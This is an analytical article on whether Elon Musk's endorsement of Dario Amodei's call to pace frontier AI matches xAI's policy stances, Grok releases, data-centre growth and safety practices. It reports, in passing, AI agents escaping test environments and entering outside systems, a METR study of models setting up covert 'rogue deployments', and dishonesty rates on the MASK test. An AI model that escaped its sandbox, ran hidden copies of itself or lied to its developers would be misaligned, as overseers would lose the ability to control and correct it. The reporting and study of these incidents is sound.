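Musk already had his own AI company, xAI, when he joined other technology executives at a closed Senate forum on AI on 13 September 2023. Edgerton (2023) reports in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* that he told the senators AI could do good but could also destroy civilisation. According to a person in the room, he was particularly worried about data centres so large that they could be seen from space. He also said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China. Afterwards he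 told reporters that the industry needed a referee.

He described this referee more fully at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. He said it would be independent, observe what the leading companies were doing, and sound the alarm if it had concerns. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to play a similar role, almost three years after Musk suggested it. xAI released the first Grok a few days after the summit, before any such referee existed.

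On 26 August 2024, Musk posted that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and undergo yearly independent audits. Musk said it was a tough call that would upset some people. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Of Musk's endorsements, this one carried the most risk for his own business, because xAI would have had to comply once it trained a model that expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later, so it never applied to xAI, but Musk could not have counted on a veto when he endorsed the bill.

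### Lawsuits and a shelved order

Since then xAI has gone to court against two state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued California over a law requiring generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a judge refused to block the law, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports.

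xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. Colorado's law requires developers of AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and health care to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination. The US Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026).

Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, so Musk can oppose both and still favour something like SB 1047. The suits fit less well with his earlier view that regulators should gain insight into AI companies before doing anything else, since California was asking for a modest amount of that insight. In Colorado, xAI argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression. If courts accepted that argument broadly, it could also weaken rules meant to prevent disasters.

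Musk seems to have made no clear public statement on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Trump signed an order against state regulation in December 2025, after months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

In May 2026 the White House came close to creating a limited version of Musk's referee. Under a planned executive order, companies could have voluntarily given national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names Musk among the people who had telephoned the president to object, and The Washington Post reported the same. Musk called this false. He wrote that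 Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still didn't know what was in the order, as Pigman (2026) reports in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

The accusation remains unproven. Musk's denial is specific about the timing, and Meta issued a similar denial about its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom the Post had also named. The evidence is stronger against David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, because several outlets reported that he called the president. But Musk's denial is awkward because he had been asking for government insight into AI since 2017, yet by his own account had not learned what this order contained. Officials had briefed leading AI companies on the draft, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump signed a weaker version in June, which asks for up to 30 days' access, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the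 administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026).

By July Musk preferred reviews by rival labs, an idea he proposed again in September. He said it was hard for someone in government without "a deep technical understanding" to judge whether a model was fit for release, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Musk built on Demis Hassabis's proposal for an American self-regulatory body, which Musk wanted to extend to China. Reviewers would have a week or two with each model and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

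The Chinese element is more ambitious than anything in the shelved order. But the plan would provide weaker oversight than Musk described at Bletchley Park, because he described a referee independent of the companies, and rival labs are not independent. xAI had also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, where six of its competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already share information about threats.

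### Slowing everyone down

Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had been saying for "20 plus years" that the world needed to slow AI down and avoid a "crazy AI race", according to Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk*. His best-known public warnings go back only to 2014, and most were about regulation.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Musk appears not to have signed. When the total had reached almost 65,000, the institute listed prominent signatories, including Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson and the musician Grimes, but not Musk, a former donor whom it would be unlikely to leave out. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign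 the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged him to sign because his public remarks were already so close to the text.

He said on Katie Miller's podcast that December, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't," according to a transcript published by The Singju Post.

Seven months later, he was no longer sure he would want to. In the July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript, also shows him agreeing that he now hopes for the best and wants to "enjoy the ride".

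He recorded that interview on 20 July, less than eight weeks before he posted "Dario is right". The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since Amodei doesn't want to stop AI either. Just after the interview, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which may have alarmed him again. But his views on slowing down had shifted at least once in the preceding year, so the post may not reflect a settled position.

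### How likely he thinks catastrophe is

In October 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that he was speaking at an investment conference in Riyadh at a time when he was raising billions of dollars for xAI. In February 2025 he told Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%.

In the part of the July 2026 interview that deals with this risk, Musk said it was "not zero" but gave no new figure. When the interviewer asked again, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. The summary on the website that hosts the transcript says he still believes in a 10% to 20% chance, but in the transcript only the interviewer mentions those numbers.

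His other remarks hardly suggest a lower estimate. He expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and he thinks humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years. He compared the gap in intelligence to that between humans and chimpanzees, and said it was hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge.

### Why he builds what he fears

Musk's usual argument starts with the claim that AI will arrive whatever he does. There is some evidence for this, since no leading developer stopped in 2023 when he and thousands of others asked them to. But he controls one of the few companies whose agreement a slowdown would need, so his certainty that nobody will coordinate makes coordination less likely. The forum post that urged him to sign the 2025 statement calls this "an awfully convenient belief" for someone with billions of dollars at stake. The claim is also about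 the whole industry, and he can still decide when xAI trains its next model even though he can't stop Google.

Musk reasons that if AI is coming anyway, it is better to take part than to watch. In July 2025 he said he would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That is a reason for curiosity, but it doesn't show that his participation makes anyone safer.

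Google bought DeepMind, then a leading AI start-up, in January 2014. The purchase frightened Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival with Altman, according to Fortune (2026). They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and served as co-chairs. Musk left the board in February 2018, which OpenAI said at the time would avoid a conflict with Tesla's own AI work. In 2024 OpenAI published emails and an account of a power struggle before his departure, in which Musk had sought control of the organisation and supported attaching it to Tesla.

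Musk told *The Economist* that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then grew out of it, and that the effect was to accelerate AI, "which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration and that he could either be sad about it or "join the club". But the same history supports staying out, because if founding one safety-minded lab sped up the race, founding another was likely to speed it up again.

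Finally, Musk argues that xAI's models would be safer than the alternatives. In July 2023, days after announcing the company, he said the safest approach was probably to build an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truthful". According to Fortune (2023), he reasoned that such an AI would want to keep humanity around because people are more interesting than empty planets.

Musk's own comparison with chimpanzees shows the problem with this plan. People find chimpanzees fascinating, but they have also caged them, experimented on them and destroyed so much of their habitat that the species is endangered. An AI could likewise understand the world accurately and still not care what happens to people. The plan also assumes that xAI can reliably give a model the character it wants. Musk mocked that kind of confidence in 2014, when he compared developing AI to summoning a demon and being sure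 you can control it, and Grok was posting antisemitic messages in July 2025.

### Holding back alone

Musk came closest to claiming restraint in the July interview, when he said that "for the longest time, I declined to participate in AI". But he was investing in AI research by 2014 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. After leaving OpenAI's board, he ran no company that built general-purpose AI models until he incorporated xAI in March 2023. Tesla's AI work, which was the reason given for his departure, continued throughout those five years.

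The measures Musk has supported since founding xAI would also have bound its competitors. That position is defensible, and he argued for it to the governors in 2017, when he said a company that slowed down alone would have to answer to its shareholders. That excuse is weaker at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because Musk holds more than 80% of the voting shares.

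## How fast is xAI building?

Nine days after Musk posted "Dario is right", xAI released a larger, more capable Grok. The company has kept adding chips and power since. Its next model is late, which Musk blames on engineering. Neither he nor xAI appears to have announced any delay, cap or change of plan for safety reasons.

### Grok releases since 2025

Developers often measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A model with more parameters can generally learn more from its training data, but it takes more compute to train and run. The sizes below come from Musk's own remarks.

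| Date | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | Grok 3 (preview) | About 3 trillion |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 3 trillion |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | No figure |
| 17 April 2026 | Grok 4.3 (beta for top-tier subscribers) | No figure |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | No figure |
| *12 September 2026* | *Musk posts "Dario is right"* | |
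| 21 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | No figure, but a larger base than Grok 4.6 |
| Mid-November 2026 (planned) | Grok 4.8 (limited beta) | 2.5 trillion |
| Unreleased on 7 December 2026 | Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion planned |

The dates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 come from xAI's news list. The April date for Grok 4.3 is less certain because xAI released the model without an announcement, so the date comes from Chatly's *A Silent Drop From xAI* (2026).

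A model's parameter count is a poor guide to xAI's progress. In November 2025 Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). That implies about 3 trillion for each of the older models. Grok 4.5 has half as many, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it at launch as the company's smartest model yet. Better data and longer training can make up for a smaller model, so release dates and test results are better evidence of xAI's pace.

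In June 2026 Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. xAI came fairly close at first, releasing Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 less than six weeks after that. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that xAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on AI-generated data and used Grok 4.5 to improve one stage of its training. Using one model to help build the next is a modest form of the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

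### The releases either side of the post

Musk had planned to release Grok 4.7 on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. The release slipped by nine days because of a problem unrelated to the essay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. xAI had apparently penalised long answers too heavily, so the model stopped too early on hard tasks and didn't check its work properly, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

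xAI, which adopted the name SpaceXAI in July, announced the finished model in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026). It had built a new, larger base model and given it a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours to solve. Deutscher (2026) explains in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that a base model is the product of the first phase of training, and that developers often reuse one across several releases. Building a new base was therefore a bigger step than tuning the old one again would have been.

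Grok 4.7 scored higher than Grok 4.6 on all seven tests in xAI's main comparison. On a test of long tasks in a computer terminal, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0%, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. xAI also says it rebuilt the model's safeguards from scratch. The company must have done most of this work before 12 September, so the release shows only that Musk's agreement with Amodei did not lead him to hold back a model that was nearly ready.

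Within two days of the post, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish its first phase of training that week and then start reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that he also said Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), Musk answered that Grok 5 would reach it.

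The schedule then slipped. On 10 November, about eight weeks after he had expected reinforcement learning to begin, Musk said Grok 4.8 had entered that stage. He attributed the delay partly to a rewrite of xAI's software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI had replaced two widely used software tools with its own systems written in C and C++, and had heavily revised the model's fine-tuning examples. Musk said that Grok 4.8's scores were improving but that he was not impressed by its current state. On 7 December, eleven weeks after the release of Grok 4.7, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing.

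xAI's releases slowed after 12 September, but neither of Musk's reasons for the delay has to do with safety. A company that was pacing itself would have spent the extra weeks making the model safe. Musk also expects the rewrite to benefit future models. If it does, xAI will have spent the autumn preparing to train them faster or better.

### Where Grok ranks

In August xAI was close to the lead. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It tied for first place with Claude Opus 5 on a separate index of tasks for AI agents, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

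Competitors then released stronger models. Musk ranked Grok 4.7 level with Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1. In xAI's own comparison, Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests but trailed it 38.0% to 57.9% on the long terminal tasks. xAI's main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol to represent OpenAI, although OpenAI's newest model by then was GPT-6 Astra.

In a Chinese interview in late September, Musk conceded that Grok trailed Anthropic's strongest model, as PCWPlus' *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól* reports. When a user asked him on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he replied that it was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He thought Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months.

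That would put Grok 5 in January or February 2027, about a year after the first-quarter 2026 release Musk had planned. In April he said that xAI was training seven models at once at Colossus 2, its largest data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he said that xAI would train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had accumulated in 25 years, in the hope of creating the world's best AI engineer.

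Most of Grok 5's delay came before Amodei's essay and so can't be a response to it. Musk's forecast for the release may also prove too optimistic, as his earlier ones did. But the forecasts do show what he wants. In September he said publicly that AI had become very dangerous, and that same week and again in November he said he expected to build a model more capable than any of those he was warning about.

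### Colossus 2

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. It measures size by IT power, the electricity a site can supply to its computing hardware, excluding cooling. The table combines the building history in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) with the group's later estimates.

| Date | IT power at Colossus 2 | Built or forecast |
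|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | Built |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | Built |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | Built |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | Built |
| March 2027 | 1,776 MW | Forecast |

xAI began clearing land for the site in February 2025. To get power quickly, it installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. By June 2026 the data centre had the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI put the cost so far at $35.8 billion.

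xAI expanded the site fastest before the essay. Capacity roughly quadrupled in the eight months to June 2026, then rose by about a third in the five months after that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave 946 megawatts on 6 November, so the autumn increase appeared in the estimates only late that month.

Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin wide enough to contain the whole autumn increase. The direction of the increase is more reliable than its size, because the group also expected xAI to finish a third building in early 2027. In August it projected 1,531 megawatts for the first quarter, and by late November it had raised that to 1,776.

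Musk's forecasts are much higher. On 29 November he posted that xAI was connecting Colossus 2 to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, for almost a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of additional power. In December he forecast that the site would roughly double within about a month. The utility has not confirmed an amount or date for the connection, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Even if all that power arrives, xAI could use some of it to replace gas turbines, and it would need more chips and cooling to use the rest for compute.

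Epoch AI lists xAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, so the site isn't used only for Grok. SpaceX has told US securities regulators that its agreement with Anthropic involves about 325,000 Nvidia chips, 凤凰网 reports, and Cleanview puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips by June, by the company's own figures, though the agreement may also cover chips elsewhere. A large part of what Musk is building therefore helps a competitor train and run its models. This makes Colossus 2 a weaker measure of Grok's progress, but it makes little difference to the pace of the industry, since a chip rented to Anthropic speeds up AI about as much as one xAI keeps.

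### The purchase of Cursor

SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, before the essay appeared. It announced a partnership with Cursor in April 2026 that included an option to buy the company, said in June that it would do so, and closed the deal in mid-August for $60 billion. That price is far more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Colossus 2 had cost by then. xAI had already used Cursor's data in training Grok 4.5.

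Musk bought Cursor because xAI was in trouble. In March he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff often used Claude to write code.

Around the day the deal closed, Musk spoke to Cursor's staff for the first time. The only account comes from The Information, which relied on five unnamed insiders, and no recording or transcript has appeared. By that account, Musk said he wasn't used to losing, that xAI had "fallen behind" and that Grok desperately needed to catch up. He also reportedly said AI models were sure to become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did.

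Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that this makes no sense, because if nobody will be able to control such an AI, its builder won't either, and being first has no obvious benefit. Musk could reply that the first developer gets to shape the AI's character before losing control of it, which would fit his older argument for a "maximally curious" AI. But that argument doesn't appear in the reports of the talk.

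The quotations may be inexact, but the substance is believable. Musk had said on the record in July that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and in November he admitted publicly that Grok was behind. If the insiders are right, he told his new employees that SpaceX must get there first. About four weeks later, he endorsed an essay that asked the industry to slow down.

### Expansion and restraint

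Musk could do all this and still sincerely want a slowdown that bound everyone. Pacing as Amodei defines it doesn't rule out expansion, and the companies haven't agreed on a common limit that xAI could be breaking. Anthropic is expanding too, so if building more proved insincerity, it would count against Amodei as well. On 6 November the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts, with 1,925 planned by 2028.

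Comparing xAI's pace before and after September is also only a rough test of Musk's support. Less than three months have passed, and companies order chips, turbines and buildings long before they use them, so Musk must have decided on most of the capacity xAI added in the autumn before he read the essay. These figures also wouldn't show a private decision to hold back a future model.

They do rule out the idea that xAI has visibly held back, as OpenAI did that September when it delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Musk postponed two models that autumn, but his reason was that they weren't good enough yet. He also doesn't appear to have offered to cap xAI's training if its competitors did the same, which wouldn't have committed him to anything unless they accepted.

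Musk's newest plan, however, is an expansion. On 27 November he gave the name Colossus 3 to a campus that SpaceX wants to build in Cochise County, Arizona, with up to 6 gigawatts of power, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The county has yet to approve it, and Arizona's attorney general has asked for a vote planned for 9 December to be postponed. The full campus would have several times the power of Colossus 2.

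## Does xAI do what pacing would require?

Pacing would still allow a company to buy chips and build data centres, so xAI's expansion doesn't show whether the company is acting on the dangers Musk described. Its safety practices are better evidence, and outsiders can compare them with the five principles for laws on frontier AI that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. xAI partly meets the first two and has announced nothing on the other three.

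### Amodei's five principles

Amodei calls his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an early outline of possible legislation. The middle column below follows Stanton's (2026) account in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | What the law would require | xAI's position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or first uses one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Has published a risk framework |
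| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block | Has accepted the safety chapter of an EU code and agreed to hire an external auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to safety practices and risk controls | No known evaluators |
| Speed limit | A barrier to full recursive self-improvement | No known commitment |
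| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | No known commitment |

The biggest change would be the government's power to stop a company from releasing a model, training one, or using one internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

He uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean AI improving itself without human involvement. He doesn't propose to ban developers from using AI to work more efficiently, as they already do.

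He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would not let compliance with the federal rules alone shield a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. xAI has spent the past year fighting two state AI laws in court, so it would probably like this part of the plan least.

Congress has not passed any of these requirements, and xAI breaks no rule by not meeting them. It is fairer to compare xAI's practices with what its competitors have done voluntarily.

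### The risk framework

xAI (2025) sets out how it handles significant risks, including catastrophic ones, in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, last updated on 30 December 2025. The company writes that the framework complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect two days later. That law requires large developers to publish such a framework, to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. xAI therefore already has legal duties that resemble Amodei's first principle. He would add a formal assessment at the start of training, when a company can still change its plans cheaply.

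xAI published the first full version of its framework in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline. The framework set numerical thresholds for two risks. To limit misuse, it required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. To limit the risk of losing control, it required Grok to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie.

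The second threshold is very loose. In November 2025 xAI reported that one version of Grok 4.1 had a 49% dishonesty rate on MASK, which counts as a pass.

MASK may also be the wrong test. In the comments on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person argued that current models know they are AIs and would suspect that the role-playing scenarios were tests. Another considered this a minor flaw compared with the choice of what to measure, arguing that a tendency to lie under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk from misaligned AI. That is slightly overstated, since a model that lies to its developers is harder to correct. But a low score on MASK would be weak evidence about whether Grok would try to escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

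The misuse threshold is more sensible, but it measures only how often Grok refuses, not how much help a determined user would get when Grok fails to refuse. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI instead tied their safeguards to capability, so a model able to give serious help with a weapon needed stronger protection before release.

xAI has also been late with model cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one and published the card about six weeks later, so the public used the model in the meantime without seeing its test results.

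### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and assigns letter grades. xAI received a D in July 2025 and again that December, when Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+.

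SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave xAI 18%, against 35% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI.

SaferAI ranked the three companies in the same order as the institute did. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, which might make its grading harsh, but that would lower every company's grade and wouldn't explain why xAI came out below the other two. The leaders' higher grades don't show that they are safe, since no company in either edition of the index scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

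All these grades are at least a year old. They predate the current version of xAI's framework and every Grok model released in 2026, so they describe xAI as it was well before Musk endorsed Amodei's essay.

### Grok's public failures

Grok's best-known failures have happened publicly on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler in replies to users and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts. It launched Grok 4 on schedule the next day, and on 12 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed an update to the software around the chatbot, not the underlying language model, and said the update had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts during the 16 hours it was live.

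If xAI's explanation is right, safety tests on the model itself might have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in what engineers added afterwards. That makes the episode poor evidence about whether Grok could help build a weapon or evade human control. It is better evidence about monitoring, because xAI took most of a day to undo a change to a chatbot with a huge audience, on a platform Musk reads constantly.

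The second failure lasted longer. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in bikinis, and Grok often did. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and British and EU regulators opened investigations.

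xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing there. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

Here Grok did what users asked, so the failure was in xAI's safeguards and product decisions. People had been making sexual deepfakes with other tools for years, and xAI could have foreseen that an image editor built into a social network would attract the same requests. xAI released the feature first and restricted it after a public outcry, and it may treat more dangerous abilities the same way. That is an inference from the company's habits, though, and xAI may be more careful about biological weapons than it was about sexualized images.

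Companies with better grades than xAI have had worse accidents of the kind Amodei fears. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta has also disclosed an incident.

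xAI was not among the companies that Mascellino listed as having made such disclosures by 30 September. Grok may have behaved better in testing, or had less opportunity to misbehave. xAI may also have looked less closely, or found something and kept it private. From outside, these possibilities look identical, which is the best argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

### Outside evaluators

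xAI's firmest promise on outside testing before September 2026 came from Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI signed only the last of these and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Companies that accept the safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. xAI thus chose the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risk.

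Testing a nearly finished model falls far short of watching a company build one. METR, the testing organisation that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has studied what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that made them, before outsiders know the models exist. One participant in the research imagined he was an evil Claude and worked out how to set up a "rogue deployment", in which copies of the model run without the company's knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments of this kind.

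xAI's competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic collaborated closely with METR on the study, which is the closest thing to a trial of embedded evaluation. xAI is not listed as a collaborator, and the study did not include Grok. xAI may have declined, or METR may not have asked.

A web search on 6 December 2026 found no announcement of an evaluator working inside xAI. A single search can't rule out a private arrangement, but an undisclosed evaluator could not reassure the public or competitors, which is much of an evaluator's purpose.

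Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has an assessor programme, though critics consider it much weaker than what Altman promised. xAI has not yet offered even a weak programme for critics to examine.

Musk's proposal that rival labs test each model before release would cover part of Amodei's second principle, but it conflicts with another part of Amodei's plan. Amodei wants to keep Chinese companies away from American chips, data centres and model weights (a model's learned values), and to crack down on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Musk would give leading Chinese labs access to new American models before their public release. He may be right that any copying would show up in the logs, but Amodei seems unlikely to accept the risk.

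### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after his post, Musk made a more definite promise. Donald Trump gathered the leaders of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Musk signed for xAI. The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the keynote at an OpenAI conference that day.

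The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control and audit, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls track each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
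3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Until then the Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal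 Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public, and so might have imposed some legal consequence on a company that broke its promise.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, celebrated the Accord, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, officials from the president's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on the schedule below. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI. The schedule comes from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

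| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in basic company standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The public can therefore check a few of xAI's commitments within weeks, though some are firmer than others. Stan notes that companies agreed to hire an auditor but set no date for the auditor to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes White House wording that companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet.

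The auditor is the closest thing in the Accord to Amodei's embedded evaluators, and Amodei describes the Accord as advocating "similar steps". But a company could satisfy the auditor provision with someone who visits occasionally, reads the documents the company supplies and reports privately to the board. The reported terms don't give an auditor the daily access or the freedom to publish that Anthropic's evaluators have.

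Musk has complained about companies "grading your own homework". Under the Accord, xAI's employees would still do much of the assessment of their own company, and an examiner whom xAI chose and paid would check it.

The board committee's independence is a particular problem with Musk because he controls most of SpaceX's votes and could probably replace directors who opposed him. Even a formally independent committee might hesitate to tell him that Grok isn't ready.

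The terms that Mascellino and Duball report do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. The signatories set no cap on compute, no minimum time between releases and no level of capability at which training must stop. xAI could meet every deadline in the table without delaying Grok 5.

### The speed limit and the pace

Only Amodei's fourth and fifth principles would slow AI development. For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of this. After training a model, it waits 14 days before letting the model do research aimed at making its successors more capable.

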